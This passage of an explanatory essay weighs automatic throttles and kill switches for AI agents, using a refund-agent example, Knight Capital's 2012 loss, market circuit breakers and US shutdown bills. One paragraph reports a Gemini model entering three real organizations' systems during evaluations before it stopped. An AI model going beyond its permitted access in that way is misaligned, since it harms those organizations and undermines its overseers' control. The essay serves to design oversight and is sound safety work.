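The rule assumes that the throttle stops all further loss. If a milder throttle prevents only a share s of the loss, the left side becomes s × p × L × D. In the $1,000 example, suppose the operator lowers the agent's spending limit instead of stopping it. The lower limit prevents 75% of the loss, blocks $2 worth of work a minute and costs $5 to impose. The expected saving is $135 and the total cost is $45, so lowering the limit is worthwhile even though a full stop isn't.

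It also assumes that the loss per minute is constant. If that rate rises, as it does when a fault spreads to more conversations, the average loss per minute depends on D and has to be estimated over the whole delay.

The rule applies to each alert separately. The shop's tripwire raises about 101 alerts a day. If each stopped the whole agent for 20 minutes and they came at random times, the agent would be stopped for about three-quarters of the day. Without a throttle, real breaches at $2,000 a minute would cost about $36,000 a day, while the agent's work is worth at most $14,400 a day. An owner with those figures should ask whether to run the agent at all, which the rule doesn't cover.

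Money is also a poor measure of some harms. Nobody knows the right L for a disclosed home address, so the shop keeps a short list of events that stop the agent regardless of the calculation. The shop pays for lost work, but its customers bear much of the harm from a disclosure, so a shop that counts only its own losses will throttle too rarely.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital relied on people to stop its automated trading software, which proved expensive on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server repeatedly sent out orders without registering that the market had already filled them.

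Knight's software was supposed to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Beginning at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but the firm hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened at 9:30. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. One account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure.

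Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for its order router. The SEC found no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

At a loss of $10 million a minute, even an alert with a 0.9% chance of being real would have justified stopping the router immediately, unless the stop cost Knight more than about $92,000 a minute. Nobody knew the rate of loss in advance, which is a reason to set caps that limit it.

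Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it with the market open. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run the old code too. People can decide wrongly as well as late, especially when they have to diagnose a fault while the damage continues. An automatic stop would have given the engineers time to find the faulty server.

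Knight is good evidence for the first premise, but it is one case, and the SEC issued its order because the failure was so large. Automatic stops that needlessly halted healthy trading systems would have left much less of a public record.

### False alarms and disabled stops

Babcock and colleagues worry that staff may disable a tripwire that keeps firing without cause, and that it may then be off when a real breach comes. The same worry applies to throttles. It counts against the second premise because the habit of ignoring or disabling throttles is not reversible, even if each throttle is.

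Raftari proposes two thresholds. When the estimated risk passes the higher one, the software blocks the action and ends all related runs. When the risk falls between the two, it pauses the run until an independent reviewer has examined it. The organization sets both thresholds beforehand and tests them for missed breaches and for the harm caused by false stops. This reserves the most disruptive response for the strongest evidence, but pauses also interrupt work, so the organization still needs precise alerts. It can further reduce the harm from mistakes by pausing one conversation at a time. It should also require a second person's agreement before anyone disables a stop.

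Thresholds also go out of date. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes the history of the rules that halt all US stock trading when prices fall sharply. The first rules, in 1988, set the limits in Dow Jones index points. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. When trading first halted under these rules, in October 1997, the 350-point limit was a fall of only 4.5%. Regulators then switched to percentages, with the first threshold at 10%. In May 2010 the market fell 9% and recovered without triggering a halt, so in 2012 regulators lowered the first threshold to 7%.

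A rule fixed in advance needs a review date. If the shop's sales doubled, its cap of 60 refunds an hour would start to block ordinary refunds. The review should happen when nothing is wrong, because during an incident someone will always have a reason to raise the limit.

### Stops that do damage

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. If an agent routes ambulances, a false stop could kill someone. That makes F or c very large in the decision rule, so the second premise fails.

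The usual solution is to send the agent's work to a safe fallback when the throttle trips. When the shop's breaker opens, refund requests go to a staff queue, and an ambulance service could return to human dispatchers. If no fallback exists, an automatic stop may do more harm than the breach that triggered it. The organization should build the fallback before it gives the agent the job, because even without a throttle, the agent or its model provider can fail at any time.

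### Stops that outsiders trigger

Anyone who learns what opens the breaker can open it on purpose. Three customers who each requested two legitimate refunds on one order, a minute apart, could cause three false failures of the ledger check and stop refunds for everyone. A competitor or an extortionist could repeat this every day, and the attack gets easier as the stop becomes faster and more automatic.

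Matching individual ledger entries would remove this trigger. More generally, a signal from one customer should restrict only that customer's conversations. Stopping all conversations should require evidence that outsiders can't easily produce, such as a refund in the provider's ledger that no gate approved. A stop that outsiders can trigger may still be worth having if the fallback works, because an attacker can then only slow refunds down. But if the shop has no way to keep serving customers and the attacker wants to stop service for everyone, the stop isn't worth having.

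### Do limits attract the thing they limit?

Even without an attacker, people may change their behavior as a limit gets close. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who need to sell and expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices down to the limit.

China introduced market-wide halts on January 1, 2016, and suspended them a week later. Jian, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The index hit both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when it reached the first at 9:42 and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

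Research on whether the limits caused the rush gives mixed results:

| Study | Evidence | Result near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese index futures, with and without halts | Sudden price jumps became more likely; volatility and the chance of a further fall stayed stable |
| Chen and colleagues | A mathematical model, checked against market data | Volatility rose sharply and made a halt more likely |
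| WFE | The four US halts of March 2020 | Traders held back just before the halts |

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also find that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, has an interest in showing that halts work, but its finding about traders' behavior is specific enough for others to check. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that China's halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. All the studies of China's halts draw on only two days of halts.

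The evidence for a benefit is not much firmer. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the March 2020 trading halts calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that the halts worked as designed and saw no sign of harm, but considered the evidence that they calmed the market "not conclusive."

These results apply only partly to agents. A market halt locks out thousands of independent traders who can all see the index and gain by acting first. The refund agent gains nothing by hurrying, and its customers can't see the breaker's count. A falling price may also be correct, since bad news makes shares worth less, whereas a duplicate refund is always an error. According to MIT Sloan, Chen questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock in 2020. Knight is a closer comparison because one firm's software was making trades that nobody wanted. But Knight's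 faulty code repeated one mistake, while an agent may respond to a block by trying something else.

The magnet effect could still appear where people or other agents can see a limit. If the shop announced that it would process only 60 refunds an hour, customers with a damaged shipment might all apply at the start of the hour. The shop can avoid this by keeping held requests in order, so that nobody gains by rushing. The choice of trigger may matter too, since the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* has a weaker magnet effect when a halt is based on volatility instead of a price level.

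### Harm that has already happened

A throttle acts only after something triggers it, and by then the first harm may be permanent. In evaluations in May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organizations. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases, but Raftari notes that it stopped only after gaining access. These cases didn't test an automatic throttle, because the model stopped itself, but they illustrate the same timing problem.

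This objection holds for the first harm but is weaker for later ones. The shop's breaker didn't help the customers whose refunds had already gone wrong, but it prevented the many bad refunds that would have followed. When even one occurrence is intolerable, the shop has to rely on a gate, a delay or withholding the agent's permission, as the first row of the latency table shows. The throttle then limits the damage if that protection fails.

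### Who answers for a threshold

If software stops the agent, or fails to, everyone involved can blame the threshold in the settings. The engineer applied it, the manager approved a document that contained it, and the vendor supplied it as the default. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem of this kind in the EU AI Act, whose duties assume clear roles for the model's provider, the system's provider and the organization that uses it, although agents blur those roles. The paper also describes the Act's oversight duties as ill-suited to systems that should work largely without people.

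Raftari proposes naming people before the run starts: an owner for the program, an owner for the environment, a security lead who can order a stop, and an incident lead. In a small team, one person can hold several of these roles. The shop could record who chose the threshold of three failed checks, what evidence they used, and who must review it. That makes responsibility easier to trace than leaving the decision to whoever is on duty at the time.

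Requiring someone to sign for a threshold achieves little by itself. US rules require a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its trading controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, five months before the losses, but certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that the executive hadn't noticed this error. The firm's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The person who signs for a threshold should therefore have seen the results of a recent drill.

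### Shutdown proposals in the United States

Several recent US proposals would require developers of powerful AI to be able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would make them keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down," as Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) puts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

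- The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
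- Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in a House committee. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the breach at the AI company Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation. OpenAI had disclosed that breach two days before the bill was introduced.

Other proposals differ mainly in who controls the stop. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies, according to Stan, and Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September. The same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and regularly check that it works. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal department that could have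 dangerous systems disconnected, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

A stop may also be hard to carry out. Stan cites experts who note that large models run in many data centers, some of which the developer may not control. IT Brew adds that when AI is part of a company's software, it isn't clear whether the vendor or the customer should decide to stop it.

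By the latency test, a government order that follows a report within 15 days can't prevent harm that occurs within minutes. The order could still keep a dangerous system from running again, and the duty to maintain a working stop might push developers to build one that can also act automatically. The trading rule that Knight broke goes further by requiring brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits from reaching the market, so these controls have to work before anyone at the firm or the regulator knows that something is wrong.
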